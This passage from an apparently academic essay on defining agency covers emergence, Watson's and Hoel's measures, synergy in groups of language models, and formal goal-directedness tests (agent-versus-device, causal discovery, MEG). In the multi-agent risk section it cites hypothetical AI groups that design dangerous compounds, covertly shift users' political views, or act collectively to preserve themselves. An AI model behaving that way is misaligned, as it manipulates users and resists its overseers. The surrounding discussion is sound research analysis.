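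The commenter thought the human mind was a poor example of a composite of agents, an idea that has been much more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. He accepted that a mind can be described that way, but did not think the description was very useful. He expected the same of AI systems built on language models, which would have separate components with different abilities and tendencies, but few that were much like agents.

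Kulveit calls a system hierarchical only if it is useful to treat at least two of its levels as agents, in the sense of Dennett's intentional stance, and this is a fair test to apply here. Much of the brain fails it. For example, some cells in the visual system respond to edges at a particular angle, and ascribing desires to them doesn't help anyone predict what they do. But a man who gives his cigarettes to a neighbour in the evening, because he knows what he will want at midnight, is easier to predict if we treat him as two agents with different aims, one planning against the other.

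The coding assistant also has parts of both kinds. Its memory file and test runner behave as their design implies, so attributing wants to them adds nothing. A subagent that it starts and tells to find the cause of a bug will try one search after another and change its approach when a file is missing, so the intentional stance is useful while the subagent runs. An assistant that starts no subagents has no such part, though it may repair the leap-year function just as well. It can count as composite only because people built it and give it work.

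## Emergent capability, or what the whole can do that its parts cannot

The coding assistant can repair the leap-year function, but its language model alone can't open the file or run the tests, and its scaffold alone can't write a correction. Repairing the function is therefore an emergent capability of the two together. Ten assistants that each repair a different function are only an accumulation, like the ten people who carry one box each.

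Whether the capability is emergent depends on what counts as a part. If the human who sets the task counts as a part and is a programmer, then one part could have repaired the function alone, and the capability is not emergent.

### Weak and strong emergence

A property of a whole is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their interactions but shows up only in the whole. No single termite can build a mound, but someone who knew exactly how each termite responds to its surroundings could in principle work out that the colony will build one, if only by simulating the colony. A property is strongly emergent if someone who knew everything about the parts, their arrangement and the laws of physics still couldn't derive it, even in principle.

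Strong emergence would mean that physics is not causally closed, so some physical events have causes outside physics. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, notes that several theories of emergence require this and that the requirement is controversial. It is hard to see how this could be true of software, since anyone with the program and its inputs can rerun it and reproduce the result.

The five-part definition requires only weak emergence. The whole must be able to do more than any part alone and more than the sum of what the parts do separately. A termite colony meets this requirement even if a perfect simulator could predict everything about it.

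### Kim's exclusion problem

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim doubted that wholes cause anything. Suppose a woman decides to have a drink and reaches for a glass. Her decision depends on the physical state of her brain, and that state is already enough to make her arm move, so the decision itself seems to play no part in causing the movement. The same reasoning applies to any whole whose parts determine its properties.

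Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, distinguish two kinds of reductionism. Vertical reductionism replaces a coarse description of the entire system with a finer one. Horizontal reductionism attributes an action to one part of the system, such as a single brain circuit. Their example against the horizontal kind is how bacteria swim toward food. A well-known chain of molecules links the receptor that detects the food to the flagellum that drives the cell, but the cell's metabolic state constantly adjusts this chain, so the same stimulus can lead to different swimming. The chain seems to control swimming by itself only because experimenters hold the rest of the cell constant.

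Their reply to Kim has three main steps. First, quantum physics gives only probabilities for what a system will do next, so the lowest level does not fully determine the future. Second, higher-level patterns can then matter because many different arrangements of the parts have the same effect. For example, a neuron typically fires if enough signals reach it within a short time. It would still have fired if the signals had arrived in a slightly different order, but not if there had been too few, so the firing depends on there being enough signals and not on their exact arrangement. Third, evolution and learning made the neuron sensitive to that pattern because responding to it helped the organism, and a description of the present instant leaves out this history.

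The appeal to quantum physics adds little. The whole has no more control over a random event than its parts do, and the argument about the neuron would be just as good in a deterministic world. That argument is stronger, but it addresses a slightly different question from Kim's. Kim was concerned with what is enough to produce an effect, and the exact arrangement of signals was enough. Potter and Mitchell show what the effect depended on. Both points can be true, and Potter and Mitchell's also applies to much simpler things than organisms. In Hoel's example, a thermostat's reading depends on the temperature of the room, not on the exact positions of the air molecules.

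Explaining why a bacterium swims toward sugar requires mentioning its ancestors, while describing a rock's physical characteristics is enough to explain its behavior. History therefore does separate organisms from rocks, but this difference has more to do with purpose than with emergence.

One can apply the emergent condition without settling the dispute. Kim compares the whole with all its parts in their actual arrangement, while the condition compares it only with the parts taken separately. Someone who agrees with Kim can therefore still accept that a colony does things no single termite can do.

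### Watson's scale-relative agency

Two proposals would replace this yes-or-no comparison with a number. Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, asks whether a system is more of an agent than its parts, rather than whether it is an agent.

Watson starts from a ball rolling downhill. It stops in the first hollow it reaches, even if a deeper valley lies beyond the next ridge. To get there, it would first have to go uphill in the right direction. In his view, goal-directed behaviour means accepting a loss now to do better later, using some knowledge of the terrain. A ball with momentum does this to a tiny degree, because it can roll over a small bump, but momentum records only the ball's latest speed and direction.

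In a system with many parts, the obstacles come from the parts themselves. Suppose two friends always want to be in the same café. Each gets 1 unit of enjoyment if both are in café A, 2 if both are in café B, and none if they are apart. If both are in A, neither will move, because whoever moved first would sit alone. Watson calls this kind of unresolved tension frustration. But if each has learned to follow the other, the pair can get past the obstacle that stopped each of them. When one goes to B, their total enjoyment falls from 2 to 0, and when the other follows, it rises to 4.

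To measure agency in this sense, one lets the parts settle from many starting points and adds up the frustration that remains. One then changes the relationships between the parts, lets them settle again, and scores the results against the original goals and constraints. If less frustration remains, the whole has become more of an agent relative to its parts.

Relationships can improve without anyone designing them. Watson describes simulations of a network that repeatedly settles into a state and is occasionally shocked into a new start. While the network is in a state, the connections that fit that state grow slightly stronger. Good solutions tend to be reachable from more starting points, so the network visits and reinforces them more often. Eventually it finds good solutions more reliably, sometimes including ones it has never visited. In a related simulation, self-interested agents could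 choose to give some relationships more attention than others. Their total utility sometimes fell for a while, then rose above the level where they had previously got stuck.

One can use the measure without knowing the goals of the whole, which is a great advantage. But as Watson accepts, the result depends on how one defines the parts and their goals. A human body serves its cells well if their goal is to survive, since trillions of them live together for decades on dry land. It serves nearly all of them badly, however, if their goal is to leave descendants indefinitely, because only eggs and sperm can do so.

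A more serious difficulty is that Watson's measure detects cooperation better than power. A whole can pursue its own goals at the expense of its parts. For example, a firm that exhausts its staff while driving its competitors out of business might get a low score, even though it is a far more powerful agent than any of its employees.

### Effective information

Erik Hoel's measure compares two descriptions of the same system, one fine and one coarse. In Hoel (2016), *When the map is better than the territory*, the system moves between $n$ states with fixed probabilities. Imagine someone who sets it to each state equally often and observes what comes next. Effective information is how much the choice of state tells this person about the next state, on average:

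$$EI = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_{ij}\,\log_2\frac{p_{ij}}{\bar p_j}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, and $\bar p_j$ is the average of that probability over all starting states. The result is in bits, and one bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Consider a system with four states. From any of the first three, it moves to one of those three at random, with probability 1/3 each. From the fourth, it always stays put. Averaged over the four starting states, each state comes next with probability 1/4. Starting in one of the first three states therefore gives $\log_2\frac{1/3}{1/4} \approx 0.415$ bits, and starting in the fourth gives $\log_2\frac{1}{1/4} = 2$ bits. The average is

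$$EI_{\text{fine}} = \frac{3 \times 0.415 + 2}{4} \approx 0.81$$

We can now group the first three states into one, called "moving", and call the fourth "fixed". The system stays in whichever of these it starts in, so each start gives $\log_2\frac{1}{1/2} = 1$ bit, and the average is also 1 bit. The coarse description has more effective information than the fine one, which Hoel calls causal emergence. With seven moving states instead of three, the fine description gives only about 0.54 bits, while the coarse one still gives 1.

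The coarse description has more effective information because it discards noise. Effective information equals $\log_2 n$, where $n$ is the number of states, multiplied by a score between 0 and 1 for how reliably different states lead to different results. Grouping states always reduces $\log_2 n$, but it can raise the score by a larger factor. In the example, $\log_2 n$ falls from 2 to 1 while the score rises from 0.41 to 1. If every state already leads with certainty to a different next state, the score is already 1, so no grouping can increase effective information, as *Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021) points out.

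According to *Emergence* (2025), a review, Klein and colleagues applied the measure to networks of interacting proteins in more than 1,800 species and generally found more causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones.

Critics, including Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee, have objected to the rule that the experimenter must set every state equally often. In the example, this rule makes the experimenter choose "fixed" half the time under the coarse description but only a quarter of the time under the fine one. If the experimenter keeps the fine description but chooses the fourth state half the time and each of the others one sixth of the time, each choice gives exactly 1 bit, and the advantage of the coarse description disappears. One bit is also the most that the fine system can transmit at any choice of frequencies, so the coarse description reaches this limit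 but doesn't exceed it.

In practice, one also has to choose how to group the states beforehand, as the review *Emergence* notes. One can try every grouping for a small system, but four states already allow 15 and eight allow 4,140. The measure can also miss obvious cases. If eight states form two groups of four, with random movement inside each group, the eight-state and two-group descriptions both give exactly 1 bit.

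Hoel's 2025 version drops the factor for the number of states and compares only the reliability scores. It finds emergence in the eight-state system and a rise from 0.41 to 1 in the four-state system. It also spreads the gains over a series of descriptions from fine to coarse, so several levels can contribute, whereas the first version only showed the coarse level scoring higher than the fine one.

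Hoel reports that the new measure doesn't depend on setting every state equally often, and this holds in the example. With the fourth state chosen half the time, the fine description scores 0.5 and the coarse one still scores 1. But both now transmit 1 bit. The scores differ only because the measure divides by the most bits each description could transmit, which is 2 for four states and 1 for two. The coarse description wastes less of its capacity, which is a good reason to use it, but it's not clear that this shows any additional causal power.

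The larger problem for a definition of agents is that neither version measures a capability. The four-state system shows causal emergence but doesn't do anything one would call an ability. Hoel's work is more relevant to Kim's question about causes than to what a whole can do that its parts cannot.

### Sudden abilities in large models

In AI research, "emergent" has often referred to size instead. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger language models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one example, a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

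In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many such jumps come from the scoring. For example, an addition counts as right only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right independently with probability $p$, the whole answer is right with probability $p^3$, so a rise in accuracy per digit from 43% to 93% raises accuracy on whole answers from 8% to 80%. With smoother scores, several of the abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly improved gradually, though other researchers have questioned how general this result is.

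Whoever is right, the dispute has little to do with the emergent condition. A small model is not a part of a large one, so an ability found only in the large model doesn't show that a whole can do something its parts cannot.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) objects to this use of the word from the standpoint of complexity science. In that field, a system has emergent properties if a much shorter description of it still predicts what it will do. For example, fluid dynamics predicts the flow of water from a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, without tracking individual molecules. Emergent properties need not appear suddenly or surprise anyone.

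They list five signs of emergence, at least some of which should be present: a new internal organisation as components are added, an abrupt phase change, compressed internal representations that the system uses, a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, and the use of abilities from one task in another. Most of these concern what happens inside a system, so test scores alone can't establish them. They find some evidence in work on image-type networks, where a change in a network's performance coincided with a change in the statistical pattern of its weights.

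Language models are a difficult case for emergence because people train them. Quartz produces a voltage under pressure because of simple interactions among its atoms, without anyone having designed it to. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence. They call emergence "knowledge-in" when much of the structure comes from a complicated environment or from training data, as in organisms, economies and language models. In these cases, anyone claiming emergence has to specify both the local mechanism and the overall property it produces, because otherwise "emergent" may just mean "learned".

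They also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which uses a few general ideas to solve many problems. A calculator has many capabilities, but it can't adapt a procedure to a new kind of problem by analogy. In 2025 they judged that language models of the time had at best shown emergent capability. The distinction doesn't affect the five-part definition, which requires only capability.

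### Agency from simpler agents

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) compares wholes with parts and defines functional agency by three conditions. A system must act toward an objective, represent how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes to maintain its performance. These roughly match the purposive, anticipatory and adaptive conditions, and each comes in degrees. A thermostat meets only the first condition. A self-driving car also models how steering and braking affect its position. People can also imagine what would have happened if they had acted differently.

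Miehling and colleagues argue that a system can have more functional agency than any of its components, and they suggest three ways this could happen:

- Acting on the world improves understanding. A child learns what "round" means because the look of a curve, the feel of a smooth surface and the movement of tracing a circle go together. An AI agent with several kinds of tools could check its sources of information against each other in a similar way.
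- Prediction leads to causal knowledge. An agent that predicts the results of its actions and corrects its errors is in effect running experiments, so it can learn what causes what.
- Comparing confidence with others exposes mistakes. People learn how far to trust their own judgement partly by finding out how sure others are, and agents that told each other how uncertain they were might do the same.

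The support for this comes mostly from psychology and neuroscience. The paper reports no experiments on AI agents, and it describes these routes as possible ones that someone would have to build for. In the first two, a single agent improves through contact with its environment, which is emergence only if the environment counts as part of the system.

Their account of subgoals fits the condition better. If one agent splits up a task and gives part of it to another, the pair has set one of its own goals, whereas each agent alone would only have chosen how to reach a goal someone gave it. As the chain of delegation gets longer, the human's original instruction constrains the later subgoals less and less. But a single agent that plans in steps also sets itself subgoals, so a team may only extend something its members can already do.

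*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* distinguishes emergent capabilities from emergent goals. It gives a hypothetical example of emergent capabilities in which one narrow system plans research, another predicts the properties of molecules and a third synthesises chemicals. Joined in a loop of testing and revision, they might design dangerous compounds that none of them could design alone. Reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, provides a real precedent. A component that picks actions without looking ahead and one that only evaluates situations can together learn to plan for the long term.

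The report explains emergent goals by applying Dennett's intentional stance to whole groups. In one hypothetical example, moderation bots on a social network might gradually shift users' political views, although each bot only filters content or tries to keep people engaged. In another, agents that came to rely on each other might act as a group to preserve themselves. Simple robots modelled on termites had built structures without central control, but as of February 2025 the report had identified no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents.

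### Synergy in groups of language models

Since then, researchers have tried to measure emergence in such groups directly. The main idea is synergy, which is information that several parts give together and none gives alone. For example, if a staircase light has a switch at each end, the position of one switch gives no information about whether the light is on, but the two positions together determine it. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose that a system's behaviour should count as emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. They distinguish this from information that only one part has and from redundant information, which several parts share.

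Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in groups of ten copies of GPT-4.1. Each copy proposed a whole number, and the group succeeded if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The copies couldn't communicate, didn't know the group's size, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too low" in the same way, the total overshoots, and it can keep swinging between too high and too low indefinitely. The group does better if some copies change their numbers a lot and others keep theirs the same.

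Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three conditions. In the first, each copy received only the rules. In the second, each copy also had a persona with a name, an occupation and a personality. In the third, each copy had the rules, a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

One of his tests takes the group's error $V$ and checks whether its present value predicts its next value better than the members' separate guesses $X_k$ do when one adds up their contributions:

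$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

Here $I$ is the information, in bits, that one quantity gives about another. Parts that don't interact can still produce a positive score, which is supposed to indicate synergy. Suppose someone re-flips each of two coins now and then, independently of the other. The number of heads at one moment predicts the number a moment later almost perfectly, giving about 1.5 bits. Each coin alone gives about 0.5 bits about that later number, so $S$ is about 0.5 even though the coins don't interact.

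Controls are therefore essential. Riedl compared the real groups with a baseline model in which members do not coordinate, and with shuffled data in which he broke the link between guesses and particular members or shifted the members' histories relative to each other. Across all the groups, synergy was higher than these comparisons would predict. It was hard to see in single groups, and only about 3.5% of them passed the usual significance threshold, no more than expected by chance. The strong overall result comes from combining all the groups statistically.

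Under the instruction to think about others, the guesses of three members together predicted the group's next error, while under the other two conditions they predicted almost nothing. But the three members' guesses predicted the error no better than those of the best pair among them, so the instruction seems to have produced alignment more than complicated teamwork. Members also settled into more distinct roles under this instruction.

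The groups were not significantly more successful under one condition than another. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl interprets this to mean that a team needs shared aims as well as complementary roles. The evidence that the instruction helped by increasing synergy was borderline ($p = 0.053$). Three other models gave broadly similar results, but the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to stop swinging back and forth.

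The experiment also did not test whether a group can do what one model can't, and Riedl says this was not its purpose. A single player with the same feedback could halve the range after each guess. In a preliminary run of 7,150 games, each additional member reduced the odds of success by about 8%. These groups had synergy but probably no emergent capability on this task.

A study by Riedl and Weidmann, described by Riedl and Rosas, comes closer. It compared what people could answer alone with what they could answer with an AI's help. On questions that the AI could not solve alone, people did better with it than without it. On the hardest questions, 31–38% of answers went from wrong to right. Riedl and Rosas count this as synergy even if the AI only drew out something the person already knew. This seems reasonable for the emergent condition, since the person hadn't managed to use that knowledge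 alone.

Riedl and Rosas also point to synergy inside single models. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues treated a language model's attention heads, the components that pass information between different places in a text, as its parts. Synergy between pairs of heads was highest in the middle layers and was absent before training. Removing the most synergistic heads disproportionately harmed performance on complex tasks. A language model can therefore have emergent capabilities without a scaffold or subagents. But Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the result of any such analysis depends on the choice of parts, outcome, timescale and measure of redundancy, and that theory doesn't determine these choices.

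### Hurricanes, traffic jams and thermostats

A traffic jam can move backward along a motorway while every car in it moves forward, and it can last long after the first cars have left. A hurricane keeps its shape for days while air flows through it. No single car or parcel of air can do these things, so both behaviors are emergent, but hardly anyone would call a traffic jam or a hurricane an agent.

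Watson's measure handles the traffic jam well. The drivers want to get somewhere and the jam leaves them all worse off, so the whole is less of an agent than its parts. The hurricane is harder to score because air has no goals. If we stipulate that warm air "aims" to rise, a hurricane helps it rise and might get a positive score. Hoel's measure would probably favour a coarse description of both the jam and the hurricane, since nobody can predict a storm by following molecules. Riedl notes that synergy occurs in very simple systems, and the staircase light has it.

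Even the thermostat meets the emergent condition if the system includes the heater. The sensor can't warm a room and the heater can't measure its temperature, but together they keep the temperature steady. Krakauer and colleagues similarly argue that all engineered systems need reliable large-scale behaviour that doesn't depend on microscopic details. The condition therefore excludes very little besides accumulations, such as ten assistants working on separate functions.

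Requiring emergence might also exclude some real agents. Imagine a small firm whose founder can do every job in it. The firm gets more done than she could alone, but perhaps nothing of a different kind. If she forgets how to do the accounts, the firm gains an emergent capability, although it can do exactly what it did before. It would be odd if this made the firm an agent. Emergence depends on how capable the parts are, so it can appear or disappear without a change in what the whole does.

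The emergence condition is more useful as a guide to what to study than as a way to tell an agent from a storm. Testing ten assistants one at a time shows what each can do separately, but it misses any capability that emerges only when they work together. Telling an agent from a storm requires looking at something else, such as how each responds to losing what sustains it. A hurricane that drifts over land loses its supply of heat and weakens, but it doesn't turn back toward warm water.

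## Purpose and how to test for it

The purposive condition requires a system's behaviour to change in ways that keep a goal within reach. It should include the sponge larva and exclude the hurricane. Those two cases are clear without a formal test, but how to apply the condition to a language model is much less obvious, and the tests that researchers have proposed give conflicting results even for thermostats.

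### Persistence and plasticity

In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow published "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", one of the founding papers of cybernetics. They called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed toward a final condition, in which the system reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. A torpedo that steers toward a ship meets this definition because its movements lead to contact with the hull. A clock doesn't meet it, even though its makers had a purpose, because its hands don't move toward any particular final position.

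Much purposeful behaviour relies on negative feedback, in which a system detects how far it is from the goal and acts to reduce the difference. The torpedo does this all the way to the ship, but a frog striking at a fly doesn't, because it can't correct the strike once it has begun.

This definition refers only to behaviour, so it applies equally to animals and machines. But it describes a goal as a relation to an object, and the object may not exist. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1959 that a cat may crouch beside an empty mousehole, hunting a mouse that isn't there.

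Later accounts avoid this problem because they rely on how a system would behave in a range of circumstances. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, names two marks of purpose, persistence and plasticity, which go back to biologists and philosophers of the 1940s and 1950s. Persistence is the ability to reach a goal by keeping to a course despite disturbances, and plasticity is the ability to reach it by changing course. A cheetah chasing a gazelle has both. It recovers its line after a stumble, and it turns left if the gazelle jumps left. Much simpler organisms do something similar. The single-celled *Stentor roeseli* switches between several ways of avoiding an irritant, in a non-random order.

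Plasticity excludes some things that persistence doesn't. In 1890 William James compared Romeo with iron filings near a magnet. Both move straight toward what attracts them, but if a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card, whereas if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he finds a way over it. The two marks together still fail to exclude some things they should, such as a river. If a landslide blocks its valley, the water rises until it spills over at the lowest point and reaches the sea by another route.

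Fulda's account also suggests an experiment. The experimenter changes the circumstances while keeping the goal fixed, then changes the goal while keeping the circumstances fixed, and checks each time whether the behaviour changes to what the goal now requires. A thermostat passes in a small way, because it heats for longer if someone opens a window and heats less if someone turns down the dial. Fulda counts thermostats and guided missiles as purposive but not as agents, because their goals come from their designers. The purposive condition does not depend on where a goal comes from, so testing for it does not require settling whether they are agents.

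The river is a harder case because nobody can set a different goal for it, and the only reason to say that it "wants" to reach the sea is that it usually does.

### Every behaviour maximises some utility function

Economists and computer scientists usually describe a goal by a utility function, which gives a number to each possible outcome. It is tempting to say that a system has a goal if it acts so as to maximise some utility function. But every system does. Take any system whose policy $\pi$ fixes one action in each situation, and define a utility function over complete histories $h$ of what happens:

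$$u_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ chooses} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The system always scores 1, the highest possible value. A payroll program maximises a utility function that rewards printing exactly the payslips it prints, and a stone in a field maximises one that rewards lying there. This trivialisation problem also affects persistence and plasticity. For example, a toy car that drives into a wall and keeps pushing is very persistent if its goal is to push the wall.

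A useful test therefore needs a further criterion. It can compare an explanation in terms of goals with one that mentions no goals, and select the simpler. It can depend on what the system would do if the world worked differently. Or it can exclude goals that concern only the system's own actions, such as "doing exactly what it does". Three formal tests take these approaches.

### Agent or device

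Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's stances into a contest between two kinds of explanation. A device explanation lists what the system does in response to each input. An agent explanation gives a utility function and predicts that the system will do whatever maximises it, apart from occasional mistakes. The observer averages the predictions of all the devices under consideration, giving each a weight, and does the same for the agents. If $M_d$ and $M_g$ are the probabilities that these two averages give to the observed behaviour, and the observer starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

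$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Orseau and colleagues built a simulated grid in which a yellow triangle moves among walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. Each agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons. Devices react only to the kind of cell ahead and to their own last move. Six kinds of cell and four possible last moves make 24 situations, so there are $4^{24}$, or about 280 trillion, ways to assign a move to each situation.

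Suppose the triangle has taken ten steps straight toward a distant red balloon, and at each step that was the only best move. If all error rates are equally likely beforehand, an agent that wants the red balloon would make no mistakes in ten steps with probability 1/11. It is one of four possible agents, so $M_g$ is about 1/44 (the other three add almost nothing). For the devices, the same calculation gives 1/286. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then

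$$\frac{1/44}{1/44 + 1/286} \approx 0.87$$

This seems high for something that has only moved in a straight line. The agents score higher because there are so few of them, while the devices' predictions are spread over a huge number of possibilities. If the observer had considered only four devices, each tending to move in one fixed direction, $M_d$ would also have been 1/44 and the result 50%. The test measures how well goals explain a system compared with the alternatives the observer chooses.

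A more principled choice is to consider every possible computer program and give shorter ones more weight. But attaching a general planning program to an agent's goal always turns the agent into a device. If the test ignores computing time, the planner's length therefore limits how much the agent explanation can win by. If the test gives slow devices less weight but ignores the time agents spend planning, nearly everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals, which seems reasonable but somewhat arbitrary.

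The test gives sensible results for everyday examples. "It wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why a stone falls in a parabola, so physics is the better explanation. For a thermostat, neither explanation is clearly better, because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that picks strong moves without looking ahead. Described as a device, the network is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short, so by this test a system can have a strong purpose without any foresight.

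An agent can also change its goal. Under a version of the method that allows this, a triangle that heads for the red balloon and then turns toward the blue one still counts as an agent, as long as it rarely switches.

### A causal test

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this approach considers only what a system actually does. For example, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe behaves optimally for stopping the water. A complicated system that behaves well by luck would be a stronger example, because the rock can also be described very briefly as a device that "stays put". They also point out that the description of a single yes-or-no choice is already so short that no goal could shorten it.

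One proposal is that a system is an agent if it would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that wants profit would change its prices if it learned its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe would not grow if someone widened the pipe, so it is not an agent by this definition.

In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

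$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it tries to go left, its chance is 0.30. Now an experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time. The cheese is still mostly on the right, but the mouse now has a 0.70 chance of reaching it by trying to go left. A mouse that wants cheese will learn to do this. A mouse that merely has a habit of going right won't.

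The experimenter must change a mechanism, such as the slipperiness of the ice, over many trials, give the mouse time to learn about the change, and then check whether its decision rule has changed. Moving the mouse by hand on one trial isn't enough, because that changes an outcome but not how the world works. Under suitable assumptions, Kenton and colleagues' algorithms can identify from such experiments which variables are decisions and which are the goals behind them.

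The thermostat fails this test. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines wiring its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder. If its designers had known about the air conditioner, they would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They say the same about most reinforcement learning programs, because the training process adapts to a new environment but the finished policy generally doesn't.

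The test's implications are less clear for the coding assistant, whose language model also stays fixed after training. Suppose someone swaps two of its commands, so that the one for searching files now runs the tests and vice versa, and updates the tool list to match. The assistant will probably use the right command for the job. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because people adjust when told that their actions will have different effects. The assistant does the same, even though one could argue that its policy hasn't changed, because it always followed the rule "read the list and pick whatever works". If nobody updated the list, the assistant would have to discover the swap from its results, which is a harder and more informative test.

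MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, raise a more technical problem. The causal test needs someone to label each variable as an outcome or a mechanism, and nothing determines which label is correct. They show that one can draw essentially the same mouse and cheese example with or without mechanism variables, but the algorithm finds an agent in only one of the two diagrams. The test also gives only a yes or no answer, whereas having a goal seems to be a matter of degree.

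### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues instead propose a numerical measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Under this measure, as in the intentional stance, a system has a goal to the extent that the goal helps to predict what it does.

To calculate it, one starts with a possible goal, expressed as a utility function $U$. The system might be good or bad at achieving the goal, so one considers every level of success it could have. For each level, one finds the policy that achieves exactly that much on average and is otherwise as random as possible. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness.) Such a policy assumes nothing about the system except its goal and its competence. MEG is the predictive accuracy of the best of these policies, minus the accuracy of guessing at random:

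$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $\Pi_U$ is the set of most-random policies, $D$ ranges over the system's decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available at each decision, and $|D|$ is the number of options. The result is in bits if the logarithms are base 2.

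Take a system that makes one choice between two options, only one of which achieves the goal. Guessing at random gives each option probability 1/2, and $\log_2 \frac{1}{2} = -1$. If the system picks the goal option with probability $q$, the best policy in $\Pi_U$ also picks it with probability $q$, so

$$\mathrm{MEG} = 1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

For $q = 0.75$, this is $1 - 0.31 - 0.50 = 0.19$.

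| How often the system picks the goal option | MEG in bits |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 75% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 25% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 1 |

(MacDermott and colleagues also get 0.19 in their own example, but for a mouse that approaches cheese 80% of the time, and with natural logarithms. In bits, that mouse scores 0.28.)

A system that picks the goal option three times out of four gets much less than half the score of one that always picks it, because each such choice is weak evidence of a goal. The evidence adds up, and a hundred such choices would provide about 19 bits, so scores from tasks of different lengths aren't directly comparable.

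The bottom rows of the table look odd because a mouse that never goes near the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it. Both score highly because their behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. To distinguish them, one can give a negative sign to the scores of systems that do worse than chance, as MacDermott and colleagues suggest.

Doubling every utility doesn't change a system's MEG, and MEG is always zero for a goal the system can't affect. MEG also deals with the trivialisation problem, as long as the goals concern the world and not the system's own actions. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it produces would therefore be pointless. For the coding assistant, one could instead test how well the goal of a working leap-year function predicts its edits.

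If nobody knows the goal, one can search through many utility functions for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested both known and unknown goals in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes blows toward it. When only one square counted as the goal, an optimal policy scored 37.8 for the true goal. When four squares counted, it scored only 18.9, because more policies would have done well, which made success weaker evidence. The search over unknown goals still gave 35.4 in that case, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if only those squares were goals.

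The score depends on the kind of mistakes a system makes. A policy that moved randomly a tenth of the time and optimally otherwise scored only 2.4 for the true goal. This is probably because MEG uses a model in which serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, while these random moves were as likely beside the cliff as anywhere else.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The calculation may be impractical for large systems, and it requires being able to run different policies in the environment. If the system pursues something that nobody thought to measure, its score will be misleadingly low. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead to different parts of the environment. They suggest that Kenton and colleagues' method of changing how the world works might help separate true goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour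 seen so far.

Each of the three tests therefore depends on a choice by the observer, who must list the rival devices, decide whether a system includes the process that built it, or pick the variables that goals can be about. Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that this is unavoidable, and that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. They may be right, but a frame-relative result can still be informative. The triangle that headed straight for the balloon was 87% or 50% likely to be an agent, depending on which rival devices were listed. If it had moved ten steps directly away from every balloon, it would almost certainly have counted as a device with either list.

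### Do language models use the abilities they have?

MEG doesn't distinguish a lack of purpose from a lack of ability. A mouse that plans badly scores low even if it is trying hard to get the cheese. A mouse with a bad nose still scores a full bit if it always goes where it smells cheese, because its choices are perfectly predictable from what it smells.

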